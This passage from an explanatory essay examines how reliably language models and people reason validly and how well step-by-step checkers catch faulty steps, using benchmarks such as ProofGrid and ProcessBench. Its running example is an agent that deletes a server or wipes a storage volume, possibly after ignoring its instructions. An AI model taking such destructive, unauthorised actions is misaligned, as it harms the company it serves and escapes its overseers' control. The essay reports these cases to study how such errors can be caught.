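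ProofGrid also provides a rough, more recent comparison with the figures from Mahdavi and colleagues. Arkoudas and Batzoglou had models check chains of equations, and recorded how often the verdict was right and how often all the details behind it were right too. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right verdict 99% of the time but got both the verdict and the details right only 71% of the time, so about 28% of its right verdicts came with a faulty explanation. That share was about 23% for GPT-5.2, about 5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and over 90% for GPT-4o, a much older model. Many of these faults are minor. Models often name the right equation and result but misstate where in a long expression the change takes place. Explaining a verdict is also easier than solving an olympiad problem, so the improvement since early 2025 may be smaller than these numbers suggest.

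A hidden error does less harm if the model expresses uncertainty. In early 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* found that models almost always claimed to have solved problems from the USA's national math olympiad, while human contestants usually know whether they have succeeded. In ProofGrid's tasks on gaps in chains of equations, models rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The three best-calibrated models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, were off by an average of 12 or 13 percentage points, and every other model by more than 20. DeepSeek-V3 declared more than 150 fillable gaps impossible to fill, typically with a confidence of 4.

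### Steps that a model rejects when it sees them alone

Models make many logical errors that they can recognise. In one ProofGrid proof, GPT-5.2 established "A16 or A15" and then concluded A15. When the researchers asked it separately whether A15 follows, it said no and gave the counterexample in which A16 is true and A15 is false. Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded A4 from "if A4, then A10" and A10, which is the S7 agent's mistake in symbolic form. Gemini also rejected this inference when asked about it separately.

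Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this epistemic instability. To measure it, they examined the proofs that nine strong models had written for the 300 hard combinatorial problems. From each proof with a logical error, they picked one faulty step and asked the model that wrote it whether the conclusion followed. The models recognised all 928 steps as invalid and supplied counterexamples, so they were not just saying no to everything. They also rated how hard each question was, from 1 (trivial) to 5, and every model's average was below 2.

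The researchers turn this into a score, the Epistemic Stability Index (ESI). Let r be the share of a model's proofs that contain a step it rejects when asked about that step alone. Then

ESI = 1 − log(1 + γr) / log(1 + γ)

with γ set to 5. A model that never contradicts itself in this way has r = 0 and scores 1, and a model that does so in every proof scores 0. The logarithm makes the score fall steeply at first, so that even a little instability costs a lot.

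| Model | Proofs with a rejected step (of 300) | r | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| o3 | 79 | 26% | 0.53 |
| Grok 4 | 82 | 27% | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 114 | 38% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 |

Of 300 proofs by GPT-5.2, 58 (19%) conflict with the model's own judgements. Arkoudas and Batzoglou put the chance of a conflict in a random proof at nearly 40% because they mistakenly read the index as a probability, even though its logarithm stretches the scale. The index also makes models that write garbled proofs look better than they should, since a step that the program cannot read never counts as a logical error.

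Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on about 84 of the 300 problems, and 61 of those failed proofs, nearly three quarters, contained a step that the model would have rejected if it had seen that step alone. Checking each step separately, even with the same model, might therefore catch many of these errors.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou think people make mistakes differently from models. In their view, beginners who don't know a rule of logic break it everywhere, and people who know it well hardly ever break it, even in the middle of a long proof. This fits with Schneier and Sanders, who wrote that models make mistakes at seemingly random points. But some of the models' errors may come from citing the wrong line, which people do too. The premise just before the one Gemini 3.1 Pro misused was "if not A4, then not A10". That premise and A10 together do imply A4, so the model may have inferred A4 validly but cited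 the wrong line.

### Errors in research mathematics

ProofGrid gives a model all its premises. In research, a model has to supply many of them itself, so it can make other kinds of error. The First Proof benchmark consists of ten questions from mathematicians' own work that had no published answers. The strongest public models of the time, including GPT-5.2 Pro, failed on nearly all of them, and the mathematicians who set the questions described what went wrong. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) sorts these failures into four types.

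Invented citations are the easiest errors to check. On a question in algebraic topology, models attributed nonexistent lemmas to Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and in one attempt a model seems to have made up an entire paper.

Another error is to assert a substantial premise as though everyone knew it. One question asks whether a certain probability distribution from quantum field theory is equivalent to a shifted copy of itself, in the sense that both give probability zero to exactly the same events. The correct answer is no. The model claimed that the distribution is equivalent to a simpler, well-understood one, called this "a fundamental result", and correctly deduced from it that the answer is yes. But the claim is false in three dimensions, the case in question. A reviewer who checks only whether each deduction is valid will approve this argument.

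Models also replace the problem with an easier one without saying so. In one algebraic combinatorics problem, the task was to find a random process that settles into a given distribution, and trivial solutions that use that distribution to define the process were not allowed. One model answered with a standard method that defines the process that way. Similarly, an agent that has to find out whether it may delete S7 could reason correctly at every step but stop after establishing that S7 has a backup, without answering whether it may delete S7.

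Finally, in some proofs each step is correct locally, but the steps together do not prove the claim. In one geometry problem, a model had to smooth a surface made of flat pieces. It correctly showed that the surface can be smoothed near each corner, but never checked that the separate adjustments agree where they overlap. The mathematician who set the problem considered this gap especially insidious because the proof looks complete.

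To see how common the failures are, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs on three of the questions. All eight failed, and each relied on at least one smuggled premise. The audit confirmed no invented citations. Half of the proofs had no phrases such as "well-known" or "standard argument" that might have warned a reader. In one of these, the model applied a real theorem in a setting it does not cover.

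Eight proofs are far too few to establish a rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also weaker than the models in the original test, and newer models have since replaced those. The audit also used questions already known to lead to unstated, unproved assumptions or invented citations. It does show that looking up every reference would not have fixed these proofs, because most of the cited works were real and the errors were in claims with no reference.

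### From wrong steps to harmful actions

In mathematics, the worst result of a wrong step is usually a withdrawn paper. In other fields, harm can be easy to document even when the reasoning behind it is unclear. The agent that wiped the storage volume at PocketOS may have relied on an unsupported premise, such as that the volume held only test data. Or it may have reasoned correctly about what the command would do and ignored its instructions. Determining which happened would require a record of the agent's reasoning and some assurance that this reasoning led to the command.

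## Should the standard be human-like steps or valid steps?

Even with a complete record of the PocketOS agent's reasoning, a reviewer would need a standard for judging its steps. "Human logical steps" could mean either steps that a competent person would take or steps whose conclusions follow from their premises. An agent that infers from a backup alone that it may delete S7 reasons as many people would, but the inference is invalid. An agent may also reason validly in a way that no engineer would, such as by reducing forty deletion rules to ones and zeros.

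### A logic modelled on human reasoning

Logicians have tried to write rules that are both valid and natural. In the 1920s a formal proof usually started from a few axioms and applied one or two rules repeatedly, which looked nothing like a mathematician's work. In 1926 the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz pointed out that mathematicians make assumptions and see where they lead, and asked whether a formal logic could do the same. Stanisław Jaśkowski and Gerhard Gentzen independently published systems of this kind in 1934. Gentzen wanted to stay as close as possible to actual reasoning, and called his system natural deduction.

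According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021), most writers think the distinctive feature of natural deduction is the subproof, a part of a proof that depends on a temporary assumption. Each logical word usually has two rules, one for reaching a statement that contains the word and one for using such a statement. With "and" (∧), you may infer A ∧ B from A and B, and A from A ∧ B. With "if" (→), you may infer A → B if assuming A leads to B, and you may infer B from A → B and A. With "not" (¬), you may infer ¬A if assuming A leads to a contradiction.

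Suppose the company combines its two requirements into one rule: the agent may delete S7 (D) only if S7 has a backup (B) and finance has released it (F). Finance has not released S7. In the derivation below, a vertical line marks the subproof.

```
1.    D → (B ∧ F)    premise
2.    ¬F             premise
3.  | D              assumption
4.  | B ∧ F          from 1 and 3, using "if"
5.  | F              from 4, using "and"
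6.  | ¬F             from 2
7.    ¬D             from 3–6, reaching "not"
```

In words, the proof starts from the assumption that the agent may delete S7. Then S7 has a backup and finance has released it. But finance has not released it, so the agent may not delete S7. An engineer would argue in much the same way. The agent's original inference has no counterpart here, because the rule for using "if" allows a step from D to B ∧ F but not the reverse.

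But natural deduction also allows steps that nobody would take. One of its usual rules permits any conclusion from a contradiction. If the register lists S7 once with a backup and once without, the agent can validly conclude that it may delete every company server, whereas an engineer would stop and correct the register.

### Rules or pictures in the mind

Psychologists disagree about whether people have rules like Gentzen's in their heads. Lance Rips and Martin Braine argued that they do, and such theories are called mental logic. From "if it rained, the street is wet" and "it rained", nearly everyone concludes at once that the street is wet. Fewer people conclude "it did not rain" from the same conditional and "the street is not wet". In a mental logic, the easy inference takes one rule, while the harder one takes a short argument from an assumption, like the derivation above.

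Philip Johnson-Laird argued that people instead reason by imagining situations in which the premises are true, which he called mental models. They accept a conclusion if it holds in every situation they have imagined, and they make mistakes when they overlook a situation the premises allow.

The two theories suggest different explanations of the S7 mistake. Supporters of mental logic can say that the reader takes "only if" to mean "if and only if", which adds a premise, and then reasons validly from it. On Johnson-Laird's theory, the reader pictures a server that has a backup and that the agent may delete, but does not go on to picture one that has a backup and that the agent still may not delete. A reviewer should therefore look for unstated premises if Rips and Braine are right, and for overlooked situations if Johnson-Laird is. On either theory, competent people will sometimes accept a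 conclusion that does not follow from the premises as stated.

The best-known evidence that they do is a puzzle Peter Wason devised in 1966. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which each card has a number on one side and a letter on the other. The four visible sides show 7, an even number, D and d. The rule is that a card with an odd number on one side has an uppercase letter on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule?

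The answer is 7 and d, because only an odd number paired with a lowercase letter would break the rule. Most people choose 7 and D, and fewer than 10% get it right. People do much better with the rule "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", where they check the spilled blood and the nurse without gloves. The two rules have the same logical form, so people who succeed only with the glove rule are probably not applying a general rule of logic. Cheng and Holyoak's theory of permission rules would explain their success.

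People also tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) gives examples. "No dogs are cats, no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines" has true premises and a true conclusion, but it is invalid. "All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is absurd but valid, if some canines exist. People often accept arguments like the first because the conclusion is plausible. A reviewer who already thinks that S7 is due for deletion may accept an invalid argument for deleting it for the same reason.

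### Do language models make human mistakes?

Language models learned from text that people wrote, so they may have learned the same habits. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families on arguments like those about dogs and cats. They measured how far belief in the conclusion affects the verdict with a formula:

content effect = ½[(a − b) + (c − d)]

Here a is the model's accuracy on valid arguments with plausible conclusions, b on valid arguments with implausible ones, c on invalid arguments with implausible conclusions, and d on invalid arguments with plausible ones. A model that ignores plausibility scores 0, and one that judges only by plausibility scores 1. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, a was 100%, b 61%, c 98% and d 68%, so it scored about 0.35.

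To find the cause, the researchers averaged a model's activations over the arguments it labelled valid and subtracted the average over those it labelled invalid to get a direction for validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way. In the two models they analysed most closely, the directions were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activations could change whether it labelled an argument valid.

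Writing out the reasoning removed most of the effect, which fell from 0.35 to about 0.1 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.21 to less than 0.02 in Qwen3-14B. This supports having models reason in steps, whether or not the steps look human. Belief bias remains a concern, though. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found it in most of the models tested, and the organisers of SemEval-2026 Task 11, a research competition, asked teams to build systems that judge arguments by form alone. One entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), uses a model to translate each argument for a logic solver, which then decides whether the argument is valid.

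Models and people have trouble with the same kinds of Wason puzzle, though many models are far more accurate than people. Abe and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on 160 versions of the puzzle, and all nine did better when the rule was about what someone must or must not do. Qwen3-14B solved 97.5% of those puzzles and 52.5% of the rest, while gpt-oss-120b solved 100% and 70%.

People tend to pick the cards that a rule mentions, even when the rule contains a "not". The models mostly did too, but on rules without a "must", the reasoning models' wrong choices were more often cards the rule didn't mention.

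A model's mistakes do not necessarily become less human-like as it becomes more capable. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used a theory that people treat a premise as a question with several possible answers and discard some of them too early. Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. In one experiment, 60% of people thought it followed that Mary has an ace. It does not follow, because Sally could have a king while John has a queen and someone else has a jack.

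Richardson and colleagues tested 38 models on 383 generated problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy. Models that users rated more highly were not correct more often, but a larger share of their mistakes were the predicted fallacies. The rank correlation between rating and this share was only 0.36, and the newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7. The researchers also chose problems that should provoke these fallacies, so the result shows only that better models can keep some human errors, not that they make more of them in general.

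### When the human reading is the better one

A more recent experiment found that many models are more literal than people. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 speakers of Catalan, English, Italian or Spanish. In one item, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, nobody has mowed it, and the question is whether Paul got €50. Strictly speaking, Mary's remark leaves this open, but people answered "no" to items like this more than 88% of the time, reading "if" as "if and only if", as Liu and Barthel describe.

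Twelve of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, stayed close to the strict meaning of "if". Eight others, including Llama 3.3 and Grok 4 Fast, always read "if" as "if and only if", even in "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven". For that sentence, 57% of human answers were that the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry. Morosi and colleagues counted the usual human reading as correct. On items like the one about Paul, Llama 3.3 therefore scored 97% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 11%, whereas grading only for validity would reverse those scores.

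Reading the rule in S7 as "if and only if" leads to a wrongful deletion. But the human reading is much safer for the instruction "If the new backup succeeds, delete the old one." Strictly, this instruction does not cover what to do if the new backup fails. An engineer understands that the old backup must then stay, while an agent that keeps to the strict meaning finds no such prohibition.

It therefore makes sense to want an AI system to interpret instructions as a human would and reason validly from that interpretation. An agent can separate the two by writing its interpretation down as a premise, such as "The company wants me to keep the old backup if the new one fails." Whoever gave the instruction can then confirm or correct the premise, and each later step has to follow from what the agent has written down.

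### What people prefer

Some researchers want AI systems to reason like people even when another kind of system would be just as accurate. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, call this cognitive alignment, meaning that a system should reason as its user would with enough time and information, and report that reasoning truthfully. They argue that people find familiar reasoning easier to understand and are more willing to rely on it. In one study they cite, the more a system's explanations of its melanoma diagnoses overlapped with a dermatologist's own, the more the dermatologist trusted it.

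The researchers also surveyed 150 people in the United States about three imaginary systems. The first cannot accurately explain how it reached its output. The other two can, but one reasons in a way that can feel foreign, while the other mirrors "how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem". Of the respondents, 86.6% said they could imagine a scenario in which they would prefer the human-like system if all three were equally accurate. The question sets a low bar, since one scenario is enough, and the human-like system has the most flattering description.

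The participants then chose a system for each of 16 tasks. A statistically significant majority preferred human-like reasoning for five, including advising on a moral dilemma, deciding bail, allocating scarce medical treatment and choosing military targets. People often disagree about what matters in these tasks, so participants may have wanted a system that shares their values as much as one that shares their way of drawing conclusions. For troubleshooting software, assessing investment risk and flagging card fraud, tasks that seem closer to deleting servers, they leaned towards the system that reasons in a foreign way and explains itself.

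Participants also rated how much various qualities would increase their trust, on a scale from 0 to 5. Moving from low to high stakes raised the rating for a clear explanation by 0.80, for correcting the user's own systematic errors by 0.76, and for deciding as the user would by only 0.37. So when a mistake would be serious, demand for a system that people can understand and that doesn't repeat their errors grows more than demand for one that decides as they would.

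These findings concern preference. The survey could not show that human-like reasoning is safer, because participants had to assume that the three systems were equally accurate. It also did not test whether people would catch more mistakes in human-like reasoning. The dermatologist result is even a reason for caution, because reviewers who trust familiar reasoning more may examine it less closely.

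Keswani and colleagues also point out that nobody can currently verify reliably that a model's explanation describes what the model did, and that even when people can inspect how a system decides, it usually decides differently from a person. For example, researchers often model someone's choices as a weighted sum of factors, but in interviews, many people described using rules with cut-off points. So nobody yet knows how to build and verify the system that most participants preferred for those five tasks.

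### Measuring resemblance

A developer who wanted human-like steps would need a way to measure them. *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Alignment Score, which compares a model's chain of thought with a reference chain that people are supposed to prefer.

For every pair of statements in a chain, a small language model estimates the probability that one statement follows from the other (E), contradicts it (C), or does neither (N). The score uses the entropy of these probabilities, which measures how unsure the small model is:

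H = −(p_E log₂ p_E + p_C log₂ p_C + p_N log₂ p_N)

A chain of four statements has six pairs, each with its own entropy. Dividing each entropy by the total of all six gives a list of six numbers that add up to 1. The reference chain gets a list in the same way. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two lists, a standard measure of difference that is 0 when the lists are identical. The Alignment Score is 100 × (1 − D).

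A high score does not establish validity, because the formula gives the same entropy whichever relation the small model favors. If the model is 98% sure that one statement follows from another, and gives 1% to each alternative, the entropy is about 0.16. It is the same if the model is 98% sure that the statements contradict each other. Suppose a reference chain ends "Finance has not released S7, so I may not delete it", and the ending is changed to "so I may delete it". The small model could become just as confident of the opposite relation, and the score would stay the same.

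Dividing each entropy by the total also loses information. Entropies of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 give the same list as 0.6, 1.2 and 1.2, so a chain whose statements have clear relations can match one where the small model is nearly guessing.

Wang and colleagues tested eight models on 1,024 multiple-choice questions, mostly about science. Models with higher average Alignment Scores also tended to do better on three well-known benchmarks, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.88. But on problems with three reasoning steps, Falcon-7B and GPT-4o differed far less in Alignment Score than in accuracy. Falcon-7B scored 73 and got 23% of answers right, about the same as guessing among four options, while GPT-4o scored 79 and got 93% right.

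The researchers also sampled several chains for each question and kept the one that scored highest for resemblance to the reference. Compared with a majority vote among the answers, this raised the Alignment Score by about 8 points on average but accuracy by only 0.57 percentage points.

The references also may not closely reflect human reasoning. One language model wrote them, another ranked them, and people checked a 5% sample. The prompts for the tested models included a reference chain for another question and instructions to copy its style and number of steps, so the score partly measures imitation. Wang and colleagues warn that a high score does not guarantee accuracy or safety.

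### A proof too long to read

The strongest case for ignoring resemblance to human steps altogether comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the proof came with a four-page note but no paper. The proof itself was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line per second, without stopping, would take a person more than six months.

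Nobody had to. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Lean's users certified the proof as correct the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same result, and several checking programs, written by different authors in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

People still had to read the statement of the hypothesis, which is short. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it carefully. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

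The premises could be checked too. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A valid proof would establish very little if it relied on a premise introduced without justification, like those Banerjee and Bhattacharjee found in models' attempts at research mathematics.

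An explanation that people can follow is taking longer. The day after the certification, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements in classical terms but proves none of them outright. Mathematicians could be sure that the theorem was true before they had a full account of why.

The proof also shows that an argument made of familiar steps can still be unreadable. Lean's logic is closely related to natural deduction, and a trained person could follow almost any single step of the proof, but there are so many steps that hardly anybody could explain the argument as a whole.

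### Choosing a standard

A company that asked only for human-like steps would approve the deletion of S7, since many competent people would make that inference. The standard fits Zhu's argument that an AI has to represent the world as people do to behave well in unfamiliar situations, though imitating the steps people write down may not produce the representations behind them. It also fits the argument that people know how to guard against human mistakes, at least where they have a procedure for it. Resemblance alone is the weakest of the options for protecting against a serious reasoning error. It is more useful for interpreting instructions, and perhaps for advice on moral questions, where part of the aim is to reason from the user's own values.

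Requiring only validity works best against small errors in long chains. A program that checks every deduction catches nearly all the invalid ones, however many there are. This check is enough where people can write down all the premises and the exact conclusion, as in the Riemann proof. It is not enough for a company's servers, where the register may be out of date or the list of rules incomplete. Checking the deductions would not reveal either problem, and a person facing millions of lines would not find it. A strict standard of validity would also make the agent state the assumption behind each prediction as a premise, which is inconvenient but shows an engineer what to test.

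For actions that are hard to undo, the better standard seems to be valid steps that a competent person could follow, whether or not that person would have taken them. The seven-line derivation about S7 meets this standard, although few engineers would write one. The standard still protects against small errors, and it lets people judge the work before its results arrive, which is what Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted from process supervision. Someone who follows the argument could also notice that nobody asked finance. The standard does little to address Zhu's concern, because a system could write a clear argument and still represent the world in a very alien way.

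The drawback is that some good arguments will be too long or too strange to follow, which is Byrnes's objection to having auditors approve each step. But an argument can be rewritten after a system finds it. A second version of the Riemann proof, released five days after the first, was about 76,000 lines long, less than a two-hundredth of the original, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that one too. That is still far more than most people would read. For a decision about one server, though, a company can reasonably refuse to act until the agent produces an argument that fits on a page.

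## How reliably do people and AI models find a faulty step?

An argument that fits on a page protects the company only if someone checks it properly. An engineer or another language model can do this, using much the same procedure. The checker splits the argument into steps and goes through them in order, asking whether each conclusion follows from only the premises that step cites. The checker rejects the argument at the first step that fails.

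### Checking one step at a time

An early version of this procedure comes from Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, number the facts in a question and list, for each reasoning step, the numbers of the statements it used. In this format, the argument about S7 would be:

> 1. The agent may delete a payment server only if the server has a backup.
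> 2. S7 is a payment server with a backup.
> 3. (by 1 and 2) The agent may delete S7.

GPT-3.5 then checked each step. It received the step's cited premises and conclusion, and answered yes or no. In this example, it would see only these three lines, without the request to get rid of S7 or anything else that might make deletion seem sensible.

Tests of the method used six sets of questions, mostly school mathematics, with equal numbers of correct and faulty arguments. When GPT-3.5 saw a whole argument at once, it accepted 97% of the correct arguments but caught 7% of the faulty ones. When it checked step by step, it accepted 85% and caught 54%. Much of the improvement came from leaving out text irrelevant to the step being checked. When each step came with everything before it, the figures were 66% and 48%.

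Leaving out text helps less when a step depends on everything before it. In one set of questions, the task was to join the last letters of several words. Each step builds on all the previous ones, and the step-by-step method caught 6% of the faulty arguments, no more than reading the whole argument did. A checker would have the same difficulty with forty deletion rules whose exceptions refer to one another.

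Listing premises also exposes premises that a step uses but doesn't cite. In one problem, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. GPT-3.5 calculated April's rainfall correctly but cited only the difference, and the checker rejected the step because it didn't cite March's figure. Final answers became slightly less accurate overall, partly because the method discards arguments like this one, which reach the right answer with defective reasoning.

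The method can miss errors that come from misreading the problem. In one problem, a girl with 10 quarters and 17 pennies receives more pennies, and the solver must work out how many pennies she has now. GPT-3.5 took "pennies" as a unit of money and converted the quarters to pennies. Every later step followed from that reading, so the checker found nothing wrong. A checker who takes "only if" to mean "if and only if" will pass the S7 argument for the same reason.

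*LCoT-GV* (Jaulmes and Alam, 2026) splits long chains of thought into steps at words such as "So", "Actually" and "Wait", which tend to mark a new thought. Stopping at the first faulty step avoids having to judge the steps that depend on it. If a step wrongly finds that x = 2 when x is 3, the next ten steps may follow logically from x = 2, and people will disagree about whether to call them correct.

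### Scores on two benchmarks

That is why Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, ask only for the first error. Their benchmark has 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from primary school to olympiad level, written by twelve open-source models. A checker has to name the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. If a is the share of faulty solutions where it names the right step, and b is the share of correct solutions it passes, its score is

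F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A checker that approves everything has a = 0 and scores 0, so it can't do well by being lenient.

*PRMBench* (2025) covers more kinds of fault. It groups them under simplicity (including redundant and circular steps), soundness (including false and inconsistent steps), and sensitivity (including missing conditions). *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that PRMBench contains over 6,000 problems and 80,000 labelled steps. The PRMBench score averages one F1 for faulty reasoning and another for correct reasoning, according to *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026).

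*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists some early PRMBench scores. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on both benchmarks but scored PRMBench differently, by how often a model finds the first error, so the last two columns below are not comparable.

| Model | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench score | PRMBench first errors found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
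| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 66.8 | – |
| o1-mini | 87.9 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 67.8 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | – | 47.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | – | 47.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | – | 48.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | – | 48.6 |

On ProcessBench, o1-mini scored higher in 2024 than any of the four recent models. o1-mini only had to name the first wrong paragraph, whereas the recent models had to label every step and may have been stricter about true steps with little justification, so the gap probably doesn't mean that checkers have become worse. Zheng and colleagues concede that some of their labels may be wrong, in which case even a perfect checker would score below 100.

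ProcessBench also no longer separates strong checkers from weak ones. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a small model (4 billion parameters) on step labels written by people, and it scored 83.0 on ProcessBench. They then tested it on IMO-GradingBench, a collection of olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs a checker accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. The small model reached 57%, and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 85%.

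All four recent models found the first error in just under half of the PRMBench problems. A checker that tests only for validity will pass a redundant step, which PRMBench counts as a miss. The figure may therefore understate how well the models detect invalid steps.

Work by agents is closer to the server example, and the results for it are no better. In *CatchBench* (2026), language models read records of failed agent runs and tried to identify the step where the decisive mistake occurred. GPT-5.5 identified the right step in 45% of the runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did so in 45% to 50%. The models started with the information that the run had failed, which an engineer reviewing an agent's plan in advance would not have.

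### How well experts agree

Zheng and colleagues had people label the solutions in ProcessBench, and their records are good evidence on human checkers. All the annotators had doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and had passed an examination and a tutorial. Three of them read each solution independently. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if necessary, a fifth read it too, until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three of the five experts agreed.

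Even among the solutions that were kept, the first three experts agreed 96% of the time on correct solutions to primary-school problems, but 48% of the time on faulty solutions to the hardest set of olympiad problems. Agreement on a faulty solution is harder to reach because the experts have to notice that something is wrong and also pick the same step.

The annotators also had reference solutions, which an engineer would lack. The researchers provided these because annotators reported that being unsure how to solve a problem themselves made them hesitate and work more slowly and less accurately, even though they only had to find errors. With this help, they still disagreed, and the solutions they checked averaged fewer than nine steps.

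This kind of checking takes a lot of work. Based on the rates of agreement and discarding, experts would have needed roughly 19,000 readings to end up with 3,400 solutions, or about 1,600 hours at an assumed five minutes per reading. The PocketOS agent finished its deletion in nine seconds, whereas a person spending a minute on each step of a 200-step argument would need more than three hours.

### Do you need the strongest models?

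If expert time is scarce, the cost of the model doing the checking matters too. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared two of the strongest models of the time, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open models, two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5. All six judged olympiad proofs written by AI models, taken from three collections with human grades. A proof usually counted as correct only if it had full marks. The models gave a verdict on the whole proof, without a reference solution or marking scheme.

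Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the smaller Qwen3.5 to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Naik and colleagues also measured consistency by asking for each verdict three times and counting how often all three agreed. The gap here was larger, with some small models trailing the strongest by about 25%.

The small models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. They did so 13.3 percentage points more often than the strong models, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Sometimes a small model repeated the faulty argument and endorsed it. Other times it supplied a missing justification itself and then accepted the proof as if the justification had been there.

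The wording of the prompt made a large difference for every model. One prompt asked whether the proof was sound and reached the right answer, while another asked for a strict step-by-step check. With the strict prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but rejected many more correct ones. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points at its high reasoning setting. Naik and colleagues suggest that a checker who goes step by step may miss how the rest of the proof resolves an apparent gap.

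This is a problem for the procedure at the start of this section, because the narrow view that helped GPT-3.5 ignore distractions can also make a good step look unsupported. *GPRM* (2026) describes a checker that also tests whether the current step still serves the original problem and whether later steps use it properly. Such a checker needs the complete argument before it can judge any step, so it can't easily stop an agent midway.

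Naik and colleagues tested whether the small models lacked ability or only good instructions by having Claude Code, an AI coding agent, search for better prompts. It produced twelve, each designed to look for errors in a different way. One uses the models' habit of filling gaps by having the model repair the proof and reject it if the repair needs real changes. The larger GPT-OSS model found the actual error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs under at least one of the twelve prompts, and in 108 under the strictest prompt alone.

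Rejecting a proof whenever any prompt produces an objection would reject too many correct proofs, so the final method makes twelve calls with eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight calls result in approval. On one collection, this raised the smaller Qwen3.5 model's score from 75.5% to 85.2%, level with the strong models. On IMO-GradingBench, the larger GPT-OSS model still accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones, while GPT-5.2 at its high setting accepted 5% of flawed proofs.

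Naik and colleagues answer no to the question in their title. That seems fair for average accuracy, although they needed stronger models to find the prompts and to mark the errors in the flawed proofs. They checked only 15 of the 140 markings by hand. For an irreversible action, how often a model accepts a flaw matters more than its average accuracy, and the strongest model still did better on that measure.

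### Error rates over a long argument

Even a small error rate per step becomes a problem when there are many steps. Let f be the chance that a checker wrongly flags a good step. If its mistakes are independent, it flags a correct argument of n steps with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a checker rejects an argument if it flags any step, and it wrongly flags 1% of good steps. If these false alarms are independent, it would reject 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, of correct 200-step arguments. To keep that figure below 5%, the false alarm rate has to be under about 0.026%, or one in roughly 3,900 good steps.

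False alarms also make real errors harder to find. Suppose the only faulty step is the hundredth. A checker with f = 1% has a 63% chance of stopping at a good step before it gets there. The company avoids the bad deletion for now, but the agent tries to repair a step that was fine, and the real error is still there when it resumes.

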